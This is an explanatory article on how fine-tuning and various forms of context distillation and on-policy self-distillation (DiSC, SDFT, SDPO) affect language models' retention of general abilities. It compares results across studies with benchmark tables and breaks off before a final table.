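| | KUP | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, best rate for KUP | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
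| Fine-tuning, gentler rate | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| Older context distillation | 32.1% | 79.4% | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

The "rate" is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The first fine-tuned model used the rate at which it learned the most about the news. For each method in the last three rows, Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten rates and kept the version that learned the most without losing more than about 5 points on any of IFEval, MATH and HumanEval. The older 2023 form of distillation needs a model to write continuations of each document first, whereas DiSC uses the document's own sentences.

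### A gentler learning rate recovers most of the loss

Fine-tuning at the learning rate that taught the model the most halved its mathematics score. Reducing only the learning rate avoided about four-fifths of that loss and nearly three-quarters of the loss in instruction following, but lowered the KUP score by 4.6 points. A paper that compares distillation only with fine-tuning at a high learning rate will therefore make distillation look much more protective of general capability than it is.

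Compared with the gentler fine-tuning, DiSC mainly learned more. It was 8 points ahead on KUP, about level on IFEval and MATH, and 5.5 points behind on HumanEval, which is nine problems out of 164. The averages over all four models are similar. For the three general tests, they show the change from the original model in percentage points:

| | KUP accuracy | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
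| Original models | 19.6% | | | |
| Fine-tuning, best rate for KUP | 39.0% | −12.6 | −13.2 | −10.6 |
| Fine-tuning, gentler rate | 35.3% | −3.0 | −1.9 | +0.8 |
| Older context distillation | 34.4% | −4.4 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| DiSC | 42.2% | −3.5 | −2.4 | −1.8 |

On average, DiSC lost slightly more than gentle fine-tuning on all three tests, but it learned 7 points more about the news. The losses are similar partly because the selection rule excluded any version that had lost too much. The rule was fairly loose, though, and still allowed the older distillation method to lose 9.6 points on IFEval with Qwen3-8B and DiSC to lose 6.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. Because Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the versions using the same tests they report, the retained scores are probably a little too high for every method.

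DiSC's advantage over fine-tuning in preserving general capability is clearer when both methods use the learning rate that teaches the most. On Qwen-2.5-7B, DiSC reached 47.6% on KUP and lost 6.2 points on IFEval and 5.8 on MATH, while fine-tuning lost 14.9 and 25.4. On Llama-3.1-8B, DiSC reached 49.5% on KUP and lost 10.2 points on IFEval, while fine-tuning reached 35.1% and lost 17.1 points. So if a developer wants the model to learn as much as possible, DiSC will still reduce its general capability, but by less than fine-tuning would.

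The biomedical documents did less harm with every method. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them raised its accuracy on BioASQ questions from 75.5% to 88.7% and slightly raised its IFEval, MATH and HumanEval scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that these documents departed less from what the models already knew. Among the versions chosen to limit forgetting, DiSC still had the highest BioASQ accuracy for all four models, but its lead over fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B was only about two of the 209 questions.

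### Does it help if the model writes the documents in its own words?

Padmanabhan and colleagues also had each original model rewrite the documents, then fine-tuned it on its own versions. One hypothesis is that forgetting comes from tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. A model's own rewording should contain fewer of these tokens, so training on it should cause less forgetting.

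Having the model reword the news articles before fine-tuning on them did not preserve its general capability. On Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning on the reworded news left IFEval at 63.9% and MATH at 28.3%, about as bad as with the original articles. On Qwen3-8B, IFEval fell from 85.5% to 49.9%, much further than the 75.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. So text that the model wrote itself doesn't protect it if the targets are still hard to predict. The hypothesis that such text protects the model could survive in a weaker form, since the new facts are unlikely tokens however the model phrases the rest. The experiment also used the learning rate that was best for ordinary fine-tuning, and a lower one might have helped here too.

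A KL penalty did poorly overall, but it preserved most of the mathematical ability of the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Fine-tuning on KUP lowered this model's MATH score from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty, but only to 36.2% with it. However, the penalty also reduced accuracy on KUP from 44.6% to 37.4%. A lower learning rate had a similar effect on this model, which learned slightly more about the news and retained slightly less mathematics than with the penalty.

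### The skills that go first

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict ordinary text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and hold a conversation. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities a model had gained most from post-training were the ones that later fine-tuning damaged most. The table shows Qwen-2.5-7B before and after post-training, then after learning the news by each method at the rate that taught it the most:

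| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | After fine-tuning on KUP | After DiSC on KUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 57.2% | 80.7% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| MATH | 27.4% | 49.9% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 49.5% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1% | 42.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| MuSR | 38.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% | 39.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 30.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

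Fine-tuning undid all of the improvement from post-training in mathematics, more than half in instruction following and about two-fifths in programming. Scores on the other four tests had improved little in post-training, and fine-tuning changed them much less.

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each test's gain from post-training with its later loss. The correlation was 0.83 for this model, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pre-trained state. Each correlation rests on only seven tests, and part of it is automatic because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained score. If that score is 2 points too high by chance, both look 2 points larger. But chance errors of that size can't explain losses of 15 or 25 points.

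Qwen3-8B fits the theory less well. Its score on Big-Bench Hard had fallen from 56.5% to 47.4% in post-training, and fine-tuning on the news brought it back to 53.9%, as predicted. Its MMLU-Pro score had also fallen, from 47.4% to 34.7%, but fine-tuning on the news lowered it further, to 26.9%. These scores are unusually sensitive to how the model answers. With its optional reasoning mode switched on, the same model scored only 11.3% on MMLU-Pro.

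The kind of text may be part of the explanation. News stories resemble pre-training text and don't require the model to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Training on them pushes the model towards writing more news without exercising the skills it learned in post-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test this by training on the same facts written as conversations. Their tests of whether divergence from the original model predicts forgetting gave inconsistent results.

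Distillation can damage the same skills. With DiSC, Qwen-2.5-7B lost the most in instruction following and mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B lost the most in instruction following and programming. When judging the other studies, it therefore matters which skills they tested. Kujanpää and colleagues looked for damage with MMLU-Pro, but post-training had barely improved Qwen-2.5-7B's score on that test, so their students may have lost more of their ability to follow instructions than the scores suggest. Bhargava and colleagues tested arithmetic and programming, but none of their six benchmarks tests instruction following, the skill that declined most when DiSC taught Llama-3.1-8B as much as it could.

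## Does more survive when the student trains on its own answers?

Padmanabhan and colleagues trained their students on sentences from news stories, which the students were unlikely to write. An on-policy student trains on its own answers instead, so the teacher corrects the mistakes the student makes. If a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token of a 200-token solution, about 87% of its solutions will contain at least one mistake, while the teacher's may contain none. Thinking Machines compares training on the teacher's text to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions beginners get into.

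The company's example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the words that began each wrong turn, so training corrected the steps that caused the error. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

Training the student on its own answers (on-policy training) may also cause less forgetting. Before the first update, the student is the original model, so its answers are ones the original model would give, and there is nothing to correct wherever the teacher would continue them in the same way. Fine-tuning on a human's solution, by contrast, has to raise the probability of wording the model wouldn't have chosen. Ordinary context distillation has much less of this problem because its training text comes from a prompted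 copy of the same model, so the argument favours on-policy training more clearly over human demonstrations than over ordinary context distillation.

On-policy training alone does not guarantee that knowledge survives, though. The student's answers cover only the questions in the training set, and when Pang and colleagues left out unrelated questions, their on-policy Qwen3-8B student lost nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

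### A worked answer for every question

Shenfeld and colleagues published their version, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), in January 2026. It uses the same data as ordinary fine-tuning, questions paired with demonstrations. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the line "This is an example for a response to the question", the demonstration, and then the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". The student's prompt contains only the question.

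The SDFT teacher's prompt includes an answer to the question the student is attempting, which makes this teacher far more reliable than one that has to work out the task from four film reviews. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model reads a user's request and a description of some software, then has to call the software correctly. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 42% of the examples without demonstrations in its prompt and 100% with them.

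The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers by hand and found valid reasoning in every one, which suggests that it did not get its perfect score simply by copying the call from the demonstration. The prompted teacher also stayed about half as far from the original model, measured in nats, as a fine-tuned model did.

They offer a second way to understand the method, as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for doing well. Here the reward for each token compares its probability with and without the demonstration $c$:

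$$r_t = \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token with probability 0.6 when the demonstration is present and 0.2 when it isn't gets a reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the probabilities are reversed, it gets −1.10, and a token whose probability the demonstration doesn't change gets 0. Minimising the reverse KL on the student's own text is equivalent to maximising this reward, so the demonstration replaces a human or program that grades the answers.

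The argument assumes the prompted model is close to the best model reachable without moving far from the current one. It is also about reverse KL, so it doesn't exactly describe the forward-KL training that worked best in practice.

### What SDFT kept

Qwen2.5-7B learned three skills separately: answering university-level chemistry questions, using software tools and answering medical questions. Each skill was also taught by three other methods. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The second, DFT, reweights the demonstrations during fine-tuning so that they act more like the model's own samples. The third was a repair procedure from Thinking Machines, which fine-tunes the model and then distils the original model back into it, on-policy, using general prompts. When Thinking Machines applied this repair to a Qwen3-8B it had trained on its own documents and some chat data,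 the IFEval score rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%, and the model recalled the documents slightly better than before.

The table gives accuracy on each new skill, followed by the average over six general tests:

| | Chemistry | General tests | Tool use | General tests | Medicine | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
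| Fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| DFT | 54.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 36.2% | 64.0% |
| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned the most and forgot the least on all three. On tool use and medicine, its average on the general tests fell by only 0.1 points. The chemistry average hides more damage, as the separate scores after chemistry training show:

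| | IFEval | HumanEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 47.9% | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.3% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 36.8% | 55.0% | 73.7% |
| SDFT | 66.8% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 73.1% |

MMLU is an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the last two test common sense. SDFT lowered the IFEval score by 7.5 points, but gains in programming and on Winogrande offset most of this, so the average fell by only one point. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by 39 points, more than half of the original.

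The choice of learning rate may explain part of that collapse. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 0.000005 to 0.00005 for each method and reported the version that learned the new skill best. Padmanabhan and colleagues had found that fine-tuning at a lower rate avoided most of the forgetting while only modestly reducing learning, but the table includes no model fine-tuned that way. Still, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SDFT version by the same rule, so SDFT looks like the better choice for a developer who wants the skill to be as strong as possible.

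The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training. GPT-4o, a different company's model, wrote the chemistry demonstrations, so fine-tuning on them meant imitating another model's wording. SDFT simultaneously changed the source of the targets, made them soft, and applied them to text the student had written.

### New facts, short answers and three skills in a row

The knowledge experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. For SDFT, the teacher's prompt contained the article and a worked answer. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

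| | All details correct | Correct but possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT's lead over fine-tuning is largest on the indirect questions, where a model has to use the facts in a way it wasn't trained on. The worked answer in the teacher's prompt made a large difference. When the prompt contained only the article, the student still trained on-policy but got all the details right 75% of the time. Context distillation from documents usually gives the teacher only the document, so some of SDFT's lead over such methods may come from the worked answer.

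Another test measured a different kind of forgetting, in which a model reasons less before it answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think normally writes long reasoning first, but the medical demonstrations contained none. Fine-tuning on them shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The SDFT teacher reasons in the model's usual way even when its demonstration contains no reasoning, so the student never has to imitate an answer without reasoning.

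The same dependence on the model's existing habits limits what SDFT can teach. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does. SDFT also works less well with small models, because they make little use of a demonstration in their prompts. With a 3-billion-weight model, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning on the chemistry questions. It scored 4 points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-weight model.

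In the experiment closest to how a company might use the method, one model learned the three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill began to fade as soon as training moved to the next. With SDFT, the model kept the earlier skills as it learned each new one. The plotted scores are scaled so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the best that either method reached, so the pattern is easy to see but the size of any small loss is hard to judge. Three tasks is also a short sequence for a model that a company plans to keep updating for years.

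In another experiment with the same SDFT teacher, a student trained on its own answers did better on tool use than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers, so on-policy training improved learning. The experiment didn't include the general tests, so it doesn't show whether on-policy training was also the reason the model kept its other abilities.

### Distilling notes from earlier attempts

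On-Policy Context Distillation (Ye and colleagues, February 2026) compares on-policy with off-policy distillation on a general test, though its contexts are notes and instructions instead of worked examples. To make the notes, a model attempts a problem, rereads its attempt and writes down general lessons. One mathematics note, for example, is that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The notes from several problems together form the teacher's context.

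They used notes because putting the model's earlier problems and full solutions in the prompt lowered its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 75.1% to 70.5%. Notes raised it to 77.4%. Nobody had checked those solutions, so the result shows that raw attempts can be poor examples, but it doesn't show that good worked examples would do harm.

Besides mathematics, the experiments used two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid while avoiding two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The instructions left out some of the rules, so the model had to discover them by playing. The off-policy baseline trained the student on the teacher's text with forward KL, and the proposed method trained it on its own text with reverse KL. Some runs used randomly chosen notes, and others used the set that had helped most on practice problems.

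| Task and notes | Before | Notes in prompt | Off-policy | On-policy | IFEval before | IFEval, off-policy | IFEval, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, random | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 67.1% |
| Frozen Lake, best | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| Sokoban, best | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Mathematics, random | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
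| Mathematics, best | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% |

On-policy training came out ahead every time, on the task and on IFEval. But the differences in retention are tiny. The largest is 2 points, which is 11 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and for Sokoban the difference is about one prompt. Off-policy distillation never lost more than 2.2 points in the first place, so there was hardly any forgetting for on-policy training to prevent. The models had made at most 50 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000005 or less. (When the context was a safety prompt, the gap on medical questions was larger, at about 4 points.)

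The learning gains are also uncertain. With random notes on Frozen Lake, the on-policy student led by 3.6 points, but the margins of error on the two scores were 6.4 and 4.0. The on-policy student led in all five comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single lead. Both kinds of student also beat the model with the notes in its prompt, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the extra problems the students practised on.

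They agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that the current student shouldn't act as its own teacher. On Sokoban, a student whose teacher changed with every update reached 18.8%, compared with 53.9% for a student with a frozen teacher.

The two methods in the table differ in both the text they train on and the direction of the divergence, so either could explain the small advantage. Gou and colleagues compared the same two combinations on text-adventure games and found the opposite. Their off-policy students with forward KL kept nearly all of the in-context gain, while their on-policy students with reverse KL kept almost none. Testing the other two combinations would have helped separate the effects of the text and the divergence.

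### Is it the text or the divergence?

There is a theoretical reason to expect reverse KL to preserve more. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, consider a student that learns from several teachers in sequence and tries to minimise its average divergence from them. Under forward KL, the student's target is the ordinary average of the teachers' distributions, and under reverse KL it is the rescaled geometric mean. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and one teacher is confident of the right one. The table shows the probability of the right answer:

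| | Confident teacher | Other teacher | Target under forward KL | Target under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other teacher has no opinion | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| The other teacher almost rules it out | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

When one teacher is confident and the other rates all answers about equally, reverse KL preserves more of the confident teacher's predictions. This helps protect against forgetting if the confident teacher taught an old skill and the other teaches something unrelated. But if one teacher is badly mistaken and gives the right answer almost no probability, the student can end up giving it almost none too. Di and colleagues find a further weakness in long answers, where the target for an opening depends on how the teachers would continue after it, which can favour a wrong opening.

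The result applies only while the old teacher has nonzero weight in the average. Most context distillation uses a single teacher, and the loss reflects old skills only through that teacher's predictions.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), the most careful experiment on the question, found that neither the source of the training text nor the direction of the KL divergence mattered much for forgetting. It tested all four combinations of the two, each at two learning rates and with three random seeds. The main students were Llama models with 1 billion weights. Their teachers had 8 billion weights and had already trained on the task, which was medical questions, science questions or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Seven general tests measured what the students had lost.

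At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average on the general tests changed by at most 1.3 points for every combination. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When Piskorz and colleagues tried a range of rates on Countdown, the off-policy students forgot slightly less than the on-policy ones at nearly every rate. With forward KL, the students were almost as accurate on the task at the lower rate as at the higher one.

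This fits what Padmanabhan and colleagues found with documents, and it makes the SDFT result harder to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates that included 0.00001 and 0.00005. If fine-tuning learned best at the higher rate and SDFT at the lower, the learning rate could account for much of the difference in forgetting.

The direction of the divergence had a much larger effect on learning. Averaged over the three tasks, students trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every combination of text and learning rate, while those trained with reverse KL scored between 35% and 72%. Reverse KL worked well on the student's own text at the lower learning rate but was unreliable in the other combinations.

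Piskorz and colleagues explain this with the gradients of the two losses. On each logit, the forward-KL gradient is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 in size. The reverse-KL gradient contains the logarithm of their ratio, which has no upper limit. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives the first one a probability of one in a million. The gradient on that token's logit is 0.50 under forward KL and 3.45 under reverse KL, and the reverse-KL gradient keeps growing as the teacher's probability shrinks. A small change in the text can therefore introduce a few tokens that dominate a reverse-KL update, but it changes a forward-KL update only a little.

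To test this, they generated text from blends of the two models, and from exaggerated versions that favoured words that were likely under one model and unlikely under the other. On Countdown, forward KL gave over 80% accuracy on every kind of text. Reverse KL worked well only when the text was weighted towards the student. Forgetting again varied with the learning rate and hardly changed with the kind of text.

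The students ended up with similar results but got there differently. When trained with forward KL on its own text, the Llama student wrote near-gibberish for a while, and the teacher's predictions gave almost no indication of what should come next. The teacher's guidance was useful only near the start of each answer. As the start improved, the sensible part grew longer and the teacher could guide more of it. After 50 updates, general ability had dropped by only about a point. But when Piskorz and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that caps the size of each update, this combination caused more forgetting than the others. SDFT also uses forward KL on the student's text, though its teacher starts as a copy of the student, so the two should disagree far less at the beginning.

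On-policy text had one consistent benefit. When students trained on Countdown with three numbers were tested on a harder version with four, those trained on text closer to what the student itself would write scored 10 to 15% higher. This advantage didn't reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

### A result in favour of reverse KL

In October 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, reported that the direction of the divergence mattered a great deal for forgetting. They train agents for work such as household tasks in a text simulation, where a wrong action early on can spoil everything after it. The student proposes each action, and a score $s$ measures how far the teacher disagrees. With probability $s/(1+s)$, the teacher takes over for that turn and acts instead, so the training text is a mixture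 of the student's turns and the teacher's. The researchers trained one version with reverse KL and one with forward KL:

| Student | Test | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | IFEval | 60.1 | 55.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.6 billion weights | Arena-Hard | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.7 billion weights | IFEval | 71.3 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| 1.7 billion weights | Arena-Hard | 41.3 | 36.4 | 43.6 |

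Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests like those people make to chatbots. Forward KL lowered all four scores, and reverse KL raised them. The two versions differ by more than 8 points on IFEval, four times the largest gap Ye and colleagues saw on the same test.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Piskorz and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 and 1.5 billion weights | 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights |
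| Teacher | 7 or 8 billion weights, trained on the task | 4 billion weights, a general model |
| Task | single questions, answers of about 100 tokens | up to 30 turns of interaction |
| Text | the student's, the teacher's or a blend | the student's, with some turns by the teacher |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Tests of general ability | average of seven | IFEval and Arena-Hard |

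A high learning rate can't explain the damage from forward KL, because Liu and colleagues used a tenth of the rate that was nearly harmless in the other study. The choice of tests may explain some of it. If IFEval alone fell by 4.3 points, an average over seven tests would fall by only 0.6, well within the changes that Piskorz and colleagues counted as small. Long interactions could also matter, since an agent in a simulated kitchen trains on short commands in a fixed format, which are very different from ordinary conversation.

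The reverse-KL version also benefited from how its loss is weighted. The loss on each token the teacher wrote is multiplied by the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.009, the weight is 0.01, so the student barely trains on it. Forward KL needs no such weight, so switching to it probably made unfamiliar tokens count for much more. Retention alone can't explain the rise above the original scores either. The teacher was a larger model, and the student may have picked up some of its skill at following instructions. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, though all four comparisons go in the same direction.

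Neither result comes from a teacher with examples in its prompt. Piskorz and colleagues ran one small test of that kind, in which the teacher's prompt contained a correct demonstration and an instruction to answer only in Spanish, both absent from the student's prompt. In three of the four combinations of text and divergence, the student switched almost entirely to Spanish. When trained with reverse KL on its own text, it kept answering in English. Once an answer has begun in English, even the teacher assigns reasonable probability to English continuations, and reverse KL doesn't require the student to assign probability to the Spanish ones as well.

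The test measured only the language of the answers, not general capability, but it clearly shows an old habit surviving because the student trained on its own answers with reverse KL. That is unhelpful when the goal is to change the habit. Pang and colleagues wanted their students to start refusing questions, and the same combination left much of the old behaviour in place. SDFT usually uses forward KL on the student's own text, which was one of the three combinations that passed the Spanish on to the student. This may be why SDFT's students also picked up openings such as "Based on the text...".

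## When does the method still damage the model, and does distance from the original explain it?

Learning rate, training text and the direction of the divergence all affect how far a student ends up from the original model, so perhaps that distance is what matters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the amount a model forgets depends on how far training moves its answers on the new task. They measure this distance as

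$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $P_0$ is the original model, $P$ is the trained one and the average runs over the new task's inputs. No old task appears in the formula. If the hypothesis is right, someone who trains a model on film reviews can predict the damage to its algebra by comparing the two models on film reviews alone.

It would also give soft targets an advantage. In the film review example, the untrained student gave "positive" a probability of 0.30, "negative" 0.30 and anything else 0.40. Matching the teacher's 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 moves the student 0.75 nats by this measure. Training on the human label until the student is 98% sure of "positive", with the rest split evenly, moves it 2.14 nats.

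### A small network with several right answers

The hypothesis came from a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has a model attempt each question several times while a program marks the attempts right or wrong. Training then makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When a 3-billion-weight Qwen model was trained with GRPO on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, it lost almost nothing on six general tests, while fine-tuned models lost more the better they learned the task.

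Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal needed far more runs to look for the cause than were practical with language models, so they switched to a three-layer network. Its task was to label a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions achieve perfect accuracy. The network had already learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much accuracy it later lost on those pictures.

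Across about 500 runs per method, a curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and both kinds of training followed the same curve. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, changes in the weights for 34% to 58%, depending on how they were measured, and changes in the activations for 52% to 55%.

Harder training could produce a correlation like this by increasing both the distance and the forgetting, but the researchers also changed the distance on purpose. For each picture, they found the distribution closest to the original network's among those that always gave a correct label, and fine-tuned a network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. It trained on hard labels that it hadn't generated itself, so neither soft targets nor on-policy text is essential for limiting forgetting if the targets stay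 close to the original model.

### Does it hold for language models?

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the same study, KL divergence from the original model accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and the researchers attributed the rest to noise in their estimates. They tested only moderate-sized models and have no explanation for why moving further from the original while learning a new task should disrupt old ones.

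In the SDFT experiments on tool use, the prompted teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model and a fine-tuned model was 1.26 nats away. The SDFT student's general average fell by 0.1 points, compared with 9.5 for the fine-tuned model, which fits the hypothesis that forgetting increases with distance. But if forgetting rose with the square of the distance, a student as far from the original as its teacher should have lost nearly 3 points. The student may have stayed closer to the original than its teacher did, or something besides distance may have protected it.

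Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two of the models they had trained on documents. They correlated each trained model's distance from the original with how far its scores on IFEval and MATH fell. After training on invented news, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, and the lowest was −0.55.

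These results are weak evidence against a universal law. Each correlation used only six trained models, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less for any measure to predict. Still, the results are enough to show that the KL divergence can't be relied on as a substitute for testing the model's old abilities.

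### Four subjects in a row

The most serious damage from a form of context distillation appears in work on SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method. The student attempts a question several times. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also contains a correct solution if one of the attempts succeeded, or otherwise feedback such as an error message. The teacher then gives its own probabilities at every token of the student's attempt, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame.

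Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO averaged 70.2% on science and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and caused less forgetting. Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about forgetting when they trained one model on four subjects in turn. Their teacher's prompt contained a correct solution to the question, so the context was closer to a worked example than the word "feedback" suggests.

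The model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes long reasoning before it answers. In the runs below, the teacher was frozen and the loss excluded the reasoning. The mathematics score comes from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The last column averages ten tests, including the four shown.

| | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Programming | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.7 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
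| SDPO on mathematics | 56.4 | 47.4 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| then science | 49.3 | 65.7 | 48.5 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| then tool use | 41.1 | 70.4 | 37.4 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| then programming | 34.4 | 70.7 | 9.9 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| GRPO on all four | 57.3 | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.7 | 69.9 |

SDPO's mathematics score rose by almost 24 points, then fell back to slightly above where it started. The damage to tool use was much worse, because the model lost an ability it had before any of this training. Its tool-use score fell even during the stage that trained it on tool use, although training the original model on tool use alone had raised the score to 55.5. The model kept its gain in science through the later training.

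SDPO and GRPO had almost the same average after two subjects, 67.0 and 66.9, and a gap appeared only after the third. This may partly explain why the two papers disagree, since a method that looks safe after teaching one subject can still damage the model over a sequence of subjects. But after mathematics alone, SDPO had already lowered the average on tests outside mathematics by 0.9 points, while GRPO had raised it by 1.7.

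The comparison with GRPO is uneven because SDPO's learning rate was 0.00001, ten times GRPO's, and each SDPO update used 32 questions compared with GRPO's eight. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move at each step. In the experiments on documents and on the direction of the divergence, learning rate had a large effect on forgetting. Wang and colleagues took their rates from the original SDPO work and don't report a run with equal rates, so some of the damage they attribute to self-distillation could come from larger steps.

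The size of the damage also depended on the model. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, the SDPO average finished at 45.6, close to the original 46.0, while GRPO's reached 59.9. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning stage, the average fell from 51.6 to 11.6 after three subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same three subjects, that model scored zero on every test.

### A teacher that follows the student too closely

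Updating the teacher during training made the damage far worse. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every update, the model learned science better than it had with a frozen teacher, reaching 76.4%. But its average over the ten tests fell to 0.05% while it was training on the third subject. It had begun to repeat one formatting command endlessly.

That command, `\boxed`, marks the final answer in mathematics and science but isn't part of the format for tool use. Wang and colleagues blame a feedback loop between the two models. The student writes the command too often, the teacher absorbs some of the student's weights and becomes more likely to write it too, and the next update makes the student write it even more. The measured difference between teacher and student fell sharply during the collapse. Because the loss measures only how closely the two agree,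 a developer watching it would have seen an improvement while the model was breaking.

Changing the order of subjects so that programming came third instead of tool use helped somewhat. The model still scored 74.5% on science and 54.8% on programming, but under 1% on tool use. Computing the loss on only a random quarter of the tokens raised the average score after the third subject from 0.05% to 23.5%. This supports the idea that reinforcement at every token contributes to the loop, though a model at 23.5% is still badly damaged.

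Refreshing the teacher every ten updates and freezing it in between worked much better, at least when the model trained only on mathematics:

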